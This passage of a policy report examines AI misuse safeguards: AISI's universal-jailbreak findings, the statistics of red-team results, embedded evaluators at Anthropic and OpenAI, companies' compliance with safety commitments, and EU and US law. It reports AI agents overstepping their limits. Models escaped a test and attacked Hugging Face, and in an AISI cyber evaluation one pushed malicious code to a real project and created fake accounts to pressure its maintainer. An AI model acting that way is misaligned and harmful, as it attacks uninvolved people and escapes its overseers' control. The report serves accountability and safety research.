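By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. It reported that these jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, and that the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Some systems were much harder to break than others. AISI compared how long an expert needed to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse. The expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. The later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. A novice would probably need far longer.

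This is progress, but the evidence comes from a single pair of unnamed models in one of the most heavily defended fields. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also cautions that a model's willingness to answer may not indicate the risk, because it does not show whether a novice could use the answers. Seven hours is still only one working day, and once an expert finds a universal jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the work.

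Progress was much slower in other fields and at other companies. AISI found that basic, publicly available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others resisted specialists for many hours. The same model could be far easier to jailbreak for other harmful requests than for biological ones. Even within a protected category, some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

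More capable models were not reliably safer. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that the scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It attributes most of the difference in resistance to how much effort and money a developer puts into its defences.

In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This makes the seven-hour figure less reassuring, since people who could never devise an attack themselves might be able to run a program that does. In October AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but might not survive fine-tuning. This makes the results of *Deep Ignorance* less encouraging, though that earlier study filtered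 the training data of language models, which may respond differently.

### What a clean result means

Suppose a red team makes 1,000 independent attempts to get past a model's safeguards and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^1000. The highest success rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5 percent:

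(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003.

The safeguards could therefore still fail about 0.3 percent of the time (roughly three divided by the number of test attempts). At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95 percent, of succeeding at least once.

The test cannot rule out that the attacker will probably succeed, though the true success rate may be far lower, or even zero. To show with the same confidence that he has at most a 5 percent chance, the red team would need about 58,000 attempts without a success.

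Anthropic tested its final filters with about 198,000 attempts and found that the highest plausible success rate was 0.028 per thousand attempts. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 3 percent chance of getting through. If fifty people each made that many, there would be a 75 percent chance that at least one of them got through. Safeguards on a popular model have to withstand everyone who attacks them, so a rate that looks negligible for one person can still be too high.

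All of these figures depend on attempts being independent, and real ones aren't. An attacker learns from each refusal and changes his approach, so his hundredth attempt may be much more likely to work than his first. Once he succeeds, he can often repeat the trick at will or post it online. But a company that monitors accounts might ban him after 20 failures, and he would then need new accounts to continue.

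Testers' attempts overlap too. Suppose 20 testers each try one idea in 50 wordings, and each idea works either in every wording or in none. The team has made 1,000 attempts but tested only 20 ideas. If none works, as many as 14 percent of the ideas attackers might have could still succeed.

A company that reports thousands of failed attacks should therefore also explain who the attackers were, how long they had, how varied their methods were and whether they could adapt. AISI's measure, the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak, better accounts for attackers learning from failed attempts because it includes the time the expert spends adapting. But a result from one expert may depend on luck, and another expert might have needed two hours or 20.

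### Who does the testing

A company's own red team usually has the best access. It can examine the filters and training data, start testing months before a release and work directly with the engineers who fix the flaws it finds. But its members work for the people who want to launch the product, and the company decides what the public learns about their findings.

Paid outsiders bring skills that the company lacks, but their incentives depend on what they are paid for. A bounty hunter earns money by breaking the safeguards, while a consulting firm may worry that a damning report will lose it the next contract. The company also chooses what they assess. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines outside assessments as evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. An assessor who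 starts from the company's claims may never examine dangers those claims don't cover.

A company can still influence an evaluator that refuses its payment. The nonprofit METR says it takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. But it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers could at least take it into account.

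Timing also affects what testers can find. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model, including METR and the British and American government institutes, had received both early versions and final launch candidates. Testers who check for misuse need both, because a company has more time to fix flaws found in an early version, but customers, including malicious ones, will use the final one.

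Government institutes don't profit from a model's launch, and they can consult officials who know about weapons and criminals. But their access depends largely on the companies' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the institutes as voluntary. An institute that embarrasses a company may get less cooperation from it next time, and the institute's own government may want to attract AI investment.

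AISI publishes only some of its findings. Until its trends report, it had shared results mainly within government and with AI companies. The report was not meant to compare developers, so it doesn't name the systems that basic jailbreaks worked on. Developers can use the results to fix their systems, but without the names, a hospital can't use them to choose a supplier.

Since September 2026, companies have also admitted embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company for weeks or months. The table compares them with the other types.

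| Assessor | Access | Power to publish | Main conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | Usually the widest | The company decides | Members depend on the company for pay and promotion |
| Paid outside tester | What the contract allows | What the contract allows | A contractor wants more work; a bounty hunter gains from finding flaws |
| Government institute | What companies agree to provide | Its own decision, but AISI has withheld developers' names | Needs companies' cooperation; its government may favour the industry |
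| METR at Anthropic | Similar to that of the company's own risk assessors | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Free use of companies' models; social ties to their staff |
| Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Their own reports, subject to redactions | OpenAI controls further access and must approve Transluce's staff |

### Assessors inside the company

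On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six members had company equipment and workspace, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

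Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an assessment. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers learned METR's conclusion and that evidence was missing, but they could not check the reasoning. An assessment of safeguards against misuse would probably be redacted even more heavily, because its best evidence would be accounts of successful attacks.

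Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Bank examiners represent an authority that can order changes, and the bank cannot send them away. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and too few staff. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company employees, and that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to such employees, of a kind that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

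Gyges is right about authority, but an assessor without it can still be useful if it publishes unwelcome findings, as METR has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that METR's findings about Anthropic's research had raised concern in the field. Personal ties are harder to weigh. Anthropic's standard says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, but this would not exclude someone who lives with one of its engineers.

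OpenAI's terms are narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: the independent evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, which specialises in analysing how models work internally.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the tests the company uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Staff can request more access, and Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. Transluce cannot publish results on models OpenAI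 uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete, unredacted findings.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an Apollo team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but it can't request them just because a finding is unfavourable, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

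Under a further rule, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it, for example that a team ignored a failed test, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it considerable control over what employees' accounts can add to a report.

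Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

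Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. The main audience for its work is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but OpenAI might still buy Goodfire, which gives it an obvious way to influence the firm's assessments.

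Little of this work concerns misuse. OpenAI's first assessments focus on whether models behave as intended during training and internal use. METR says its purpose is to understand whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Such a study could find that a model never deceives its developer without establishing whether the model would help a fraudster. The consulting firm Accenture's work at Anthropic will be more relevant to misuse, since it includes red-teaming models and testing safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

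Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Their partnership has a more familiar conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Companies already pay the accountants who audit their books, but those accountants work under independence rules that AI assessors do not yet have. Anthropic set a target of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

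### An independent assessor, undefined

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator. Avani Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*) objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

A company could say that an independent assessor had examined its controls if it gave a nonprofit months of access and permission to publish. It could make the same claim if it hired the consultants who designed its filters and showed their favourable report to its board.

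Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments of this kind, as her article discloses. She recommends minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Such rules would probably bring business to accredited firms like hers and could exclude small research groups that understand models better than most auditors do. Her commercial interest is a reason to be careful with her recommendations, but it doesn't weaken the objection.

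Desai also accepts that assessments need technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, as well as auditors, who know how to examine a company's controls and the evidence behind them. She warns that smaller developers may be unable to afford elaborate assessments. This matters for misuse because attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

Assessors would also need comparable methods. Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare and that reproducing a test may require access to the model's weights, EconoTimes reported. The software around a model also affects results, since a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one. Two assessors who test the same model with different tools may reach opposite conclusions even if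 neither has made a mistake.

Some standards are starting to appear. Transluce will report the conditions of its work at OpenAI using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Desai cites a new service from the American accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC, which combines an audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Regular retesting would help fill the gap that the commitments leave after a repair. But a company that signed the accord can ignore these standards, because the accord does not specify any.

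### Tests that cause harm

To find out what a model can do, testers often have to remove the safeguards that would contain it. In one of the escapes from testing in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the problem arose long before the final version that outsiders usually test, so a check just before release could not have caught it.

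An incident at AISI shows the role of reduced safeguards more clearly. In July, agents in what AISI called a routine cyber evaluation took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Those safeguards are meant to stop a person from directing such an attack, though this incident was not itself misuse.

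Cutting off internet access would prevent most such incidents but make the tests somewhat less realistic. A simulated network can omit the untidy features of a real one, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. There is still a strong case for isolating hacking tests by default, because the owners of outside systems never agreed to take part. In October, AISI described security changes it had made to its evaluations and said that work remained.

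Assessors can also become targets. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public models on METR's account, and they used a substantial amount of credit (METR, 2026). In May others systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes that neither incident revealed sensitive information. An attacker who stole access to a model without safeguards would gain far more, so a developer that opens its models to more outside testers must check the security of more organisations.

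## Whether companies have kept their commitments

The White House commitments didn't assign anyone to check whether companies kept them, so academics, nonprofits and journalists have done it, mostly using what companies publish about themselves. The largest developers have at least partly kept many of their promises to test models and report on them. There is much less evidence that companies guard their model weights well or fix the problems that outsiders find.

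### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that had accepted them. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required for its flagship model. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

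The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent). Apple, which joined a year after the first companies, scored lowest, with 4 (13 percent). The table shows the six commitments most directly relevant to misuse.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance data | 92% | 14 | 1 |
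| Public reports | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 0 or 1 | 11 or 10 |

The weight-security row has two sets of figures because the paper is inconsistent. Its abstract gives an average of 17 percent and its results section gives 22.9 percent. The difference is due to Palantir, which the text lists among 11 companies with no points but the tables credit with all three points. The text also states that no company got full marks and that only Anthropic disclosed an insider-threat programme, so 17 percent fits more of the paper. The overall average rounds to 53 percent with either figure.

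OpenAI and Anthropic earned all three points for red-teaming. Google, Meta and Nvidia earned two, while Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI earned one. Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce earned none. Seven companies showed that they had run internal tests and eight showed that they had used outside testers, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered every risk the commitment lists.

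That last result probably understates how common testing for misuse was. The list includes bias and a model's ability to copy itself, so a company could test thoroughly for help with weapons and hacking and still not earn the point. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first commitments, reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-copying. Meta replied that it did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously.

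The watermarking score is too high because companies that made no audio or image models got most of their points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84 percent, higher than the result for any other commitment.

Companies were best at keeping commitments that suited their business. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published safety evaluations.

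Some companies judged their own compliance more favourably than Wang and colleagues did. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

A company can lose a point without having broken a promise. The July 2023 commitments applied mainly to models stronger than any then on the market, and few of these companies have ever made such a model. Some hardly develop models and so have few weights to protect. The wording was also hard to apply. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and at first agreed on only 363 of 480 judgements, about three-quarters.

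### What companies did with outsiders' findings

Even a company that tests its models well may ignore what others discover about them. Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

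Most of these findings did not call for a response. The researchers kept 211 that were unfavourable, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible hazard of a type covered by developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86 percent, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

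A company's action counted as a response only if the company announced a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Suppose a nonprofit reports that rewording a request makes a model write working malware. If the company retrains its filter a week later without announcing it, or announces the better filter without mentioning the nonprofit, the finding is recorded as unanswered.

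Governments did little more. The team reported that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86 percent covers more than misuse, because developers' policies also address dangers such as a model escaping its developer's control. Requiring an identifiable model or developer also excludes some important evidence on misuse. For example, AISI reported that basic jailbreaks worked on some recent systems but did not name the systems, so outsiders cannot check whether their developers responded.

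### When a company publishes nothing

Both studies measure public evidence of action rather than action itself. If companies keep a share *k* of their promises and document a share *d* of those they keep, a study of public documents will find a score of

*s* = *k* × *d*.

A score of 17 percent for weight security covers only what companies documented. They may have done almost nothing and documented all of it, or done everything the White House asked and documented a sixth of it. In the Belfer Center study, companies documented a proper response to 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14 percent. If they fixed half of the others without documenting it, the true figure would be 57 percent.

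The formula also works only if what companies publish is true and sufficient. Wang and colleagues did not inspect anyone's systems, and they gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. A company with a well-written policy could therefore earn a point for a practice that barely existed.

Companies have some good reasons to stay silent. Describing in detail how they protect their model weights could help someone steal them, and they may lack permission to disclose what they have shared with a government. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these reasons. They also acknowledge that only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything.

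They argue that companies should provide evidence anyway. The companies made these promises publicly, one stated aim was to earn public trust, and many had spoken in favour of transparency. Relying on companies' own disclosures is also fair in one respect, since each can raise its score by publishing more. For every indicator on weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn the point. Other companies could presumably confirm that they have an insider-threat programme without describing how it catches people.

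Casper and his colleagues looked for company responses that outsiders could attribute and verify. If a company fixes a flaw privately, the evaluator who found it may not know whether to test again, and customers cannot tell whether they were exposed. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that companies would act more consistently if there were formal procedures for response and follow-up.

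A company can run an excellent security programme without publishing anything about it, so a low score on weight security is fairly weak evidence of neglect. A lack of published information is stronger evidence in the case of bounty programmes, which can't attract reports if nobody knows about them. Half of the companies had published nothing to show that they rewarded people for finding flaws in their AI systems, and most of those probably had no such programme.

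### Security warnings inside OpenAI

Employees and leaked documents can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (29 September 2026) described emails in which two employees warned top executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's models got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

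OpenAI also initially dismissed reports from independent researchers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the Times report. The account says the researchers had found flaws that let them see employees' internal messages, the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations. OpenAI replied that it does its best to maintain safety and takes reports and concerns seriously, as reported in South Korea by 이 (2026) in *NYT “오픈AI가 가장 심각”…직원이 AI 보안문제 경고했지만 묵살?*.

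The two employees were worried about testing and monitoring, not about customers misusing the models. But a company that rushes its tests to meet a launch date will also have less time to look for misuse. In 2024, an OpenAI whistleblower had made a similar complaint, telling the Washington Post that the company planned GPT-4o's launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Transformer cited the Post's account that OpenAI had squeezed internal testing into one week.

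The outside researchers' experience bears more directly on the 2023 commitments, in which companies promised to reward people who report weaknesses. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on this for 2024. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can have a bounty programme and still dismiss a particular report, and the commitment did not require it to respond.

A Reuters investigation, carried in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), reported that staff had security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, citing five people familiar with the matter. These concerns included who could reach the company's code, research documents and internal tools, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), which also reported that OpenAI disputes the criticism and says it keeps sensitive systems protected. Anonymous recollections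 are weaker evidence than the emails that the Times saw. Access to code or messages doesn't necessarily give anyone the model weights, which a company can guard separately.

### The latest ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the broadest recent comparison of companies. The institute is a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts then graded nine companies from A to F. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for the three categories most relevant to misuse.

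| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Meta's grade rose from a D, OpenAI's fell from a C+, and xAI's and DeepSeek's each fell from a D. No company earned a B overall.

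These grades cover safety in general, so a poor one doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. The experts also considered military work, whistleblower protections and plans for controlling extremely powerful AI. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. DeepSeek and Alibaba did badly partly because they had published no safety framework, but neither had signed the Seoul commitments that called for one.

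Z.ai, by contrast, did sign at Seoul, under its earlier name, Zhipu. Signatories agreed to publish a framework by February 2025, and the index found that Z.ai still had none more than a year later. This is one of the clearest breaches on record, because the promise had a deadline and anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

Another new rating is based on models' behaviour instead of companies' documents. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. A company with a good policy would score badly if its model were easily tricked. But such tests can't show whether the company would notice an attacker's account and close it.

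### Late reports and rewritten policies

Some companies have published safety reports late or left them out. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first model card for it about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report and said it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

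Vague wording makes it hard to call these cases breaches. The White House commitments required a report on each "significant" new release within scope, and a company can argue that an experimental version or a cheaper model is neither significant nor in scope. The commitments also set no deadline, so a company arguably complies even if it publishes the report weeks after launch, when customers and attackers have already been using the model.

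xAI also missed a deadline that it had set for itself. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised one within three months, but took until August. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that no procedure connected the thresholds in xAI's framework to its decisions about releasing models, which made them "effectively non-binding". A threshold with no bearing on releases defeats the purpose of the Seoul commitments, which xAI had signed.

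According to the index, the companies with better frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic made its change in the third version of its policy, and the index recommends that the company reverse it.

These changes seem inconsistent with the Seoul text, which makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue development. When the companies made the promise in May 2024, there was already a risk that a company pausing alone might only lose customers to a less careful developer.

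Other revisions have expanded the policies. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company, and Meta's describes in more detail how it identifies risks. OpenAI narrowed its framework in April 2025 by removing persuasion from the risks it tracks, which left persuasion to be handled by its usage rules and other measures. As a result, Google DeepMind's framework covers the use of a model for political manipulation, but OpenAI's does not.

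A strict threshold gives little protection if the people responsible for a launch can waive it. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's internal safety advisory group, and it found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement.

### Promises kept and practices that spread

Safety frameworks are probably the best example of a commitment that changed what companies do. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from August 2024, compared only three policies. Meta's framework and xAI's draft appeared in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks and expanded them. Approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States may explain the later revisions, but not the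 cluster of first versions in early 2025.

Companies have also gone beyond their promise to "work toward" sharing information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to exchange information on threats and vulnerabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). If one of them discovers a new jailbreak, it now has an agreed way to warn the others, though how often they use it is not public.

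Several developers now publish reports on the misuse they catch. Anthropic's reports describe real attempts to exploit its models, how the company detected them and how it responded. It also publishes counts of banned accounts, processed appeals and reports of child sexual abuse material. OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses it has disrupted. These publications don't show how much misuse the companies miss, but they give other developers and the police examples of what to look for, and they are fairly good evidence that the companies are monitoring accounts.

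The companies' bounty programmes were weak at first but have improved. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracked the companies' safety efforts, told Transformer that the commitment was worded so vaguely that a company could meet it with a programme that excluded many problems with its models. OpenAI's programme excluded such problems, and the Google, Microsoft and Meta programmes excluded jailbreaks. Anthropic has since paid testers to attack its filters for months at a time, and by 2026 Meta's bounties covered catastrophic risks.

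Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found that most frontier developers now document their safety tests, including tests for chemical and biological misuse. However, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* points out that most companies publish results from either before or after they add safeguards, but not both. Readers need both to judge the remaining risk.

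Outside testing has spread even to companies with poor grades. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), xAI said in a survey that it had commissioned external tests before using a model widely inside the company, but it did not name the testers. xAI gave them a version without safety training or filters. Google DeepMind paid outsiders to run tests, but its own experts rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports.

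*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let METR publish the report without their approval. According to the report, METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. Still, no commitment in force at the time required the four competitors to share such information with the same outside group.

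Companies do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 model reports and found that 68 percent were internal. The same few outside organisations, some of them funded by developers, appeared repeatedly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers often get limited access and little time. It is too early to judge the White House accord's promise of an external auditor, because the deadline for hiring one is 31 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House body set that deadline.

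It is uncertain how much of this the companies would have done anyway. In the study by Wang and colleagues, members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74 percent on average, and the other companies 41 percent. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the eight that joined in September 2023. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices already matched the commitments more closely. These companies also had the most capable models, and so the most to test. Comparing scores from before and after the commitments would be more informative, but nobody scored the companies in early 2023.

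Anthropic has a web page that lists each of its commitments and the steps it has taken to meet them, which makes its record easier to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that other developers publish similar pages. The page is the company's own account, but it contains specific claims that critics can dispute, and a similar page would cost a large company very little.

The most expensive promise for a company to keep is to hold back a product. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in 2026 because it did not consider its misuse filters good enough. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models that September and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, apparently in response to models acting on their own rather than to misuse. Both companies had already weakened their written pledges to pause. They showed more restraint than their policies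 required, but those policies leave them freer to decide differently next time.

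## The laws and government powers behind the commitments

The voluntary commitments carry no penalties of their own, but breaking one can also break a law. The European Union imposes duties on developers of the most capable models whether or not they have made any commitments. California can penalise a large developer for departing from its own published safety policy, and New York will be able to do so from January 2027. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. The federal government also reviews some models before release, and in June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of them.

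The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Operations" are the individual calculations that a developer's computers perform to train a model.

| Law or power | Who it covers | What it requires | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, heavier duties | Developers offering models with "systemic risk" in the EU, presumed above 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect against intruders | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
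| California's frontier AI act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, mostly those with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same, for models developed or used in New York | The same, plus registration with the state | State attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
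| FTC's consumer protection powers | Most companies | Avoid unfair or deceptive practices | FTC | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
| Federal testing framework | Developers of leading closed models, by press accounts | Nothing; they may submit a model up to 30 days before release | Nobody | None |
| Export controls | Exporters of technology the government controls | Get a licence or stop the export | Commerce Department | Fines, and prison for wilful breaches |

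### European duties for the most capable models

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. It adds heavier duties for models with systemic risk, which roughly means that their advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes this risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted. Italy, France and Germany had opposed a two-tier system like this in their 2023 non-paper.

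A developer of such a model has four main duties. It must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the equipment it runs on from intruders.

The duty to reduce risk goes further than the White House commitments because a company can't comply just by finding and reporting a weakness. However, the duty covers only systemic risks. It might apply to a weakness that helps thousands of people break into hospitals, but probably not to one that helps a man clone his neighbour's voice.

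The rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. A Chinese developer of open-weight models can therefore have the same duties as OpenAI. But an order to withdraw its model would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

EU law addresses sexual imagery more directly. A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material is due to start on 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In January, the Commission had already opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after manipulated explicit images from the Grok chatbot appeared there. Both measures can apply even if a company has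 promised nothing and the harm is smaller than the kind frontier safety policies cover.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states its duties in general terms, so the EU had 13 independent experts draw up a code that explains how companies can meet them. The code came out on 10 July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the few developers of models with systemic risk. Under it, they must write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks they will accept, and report to the Commission's AI Office on each model. They must always consider the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

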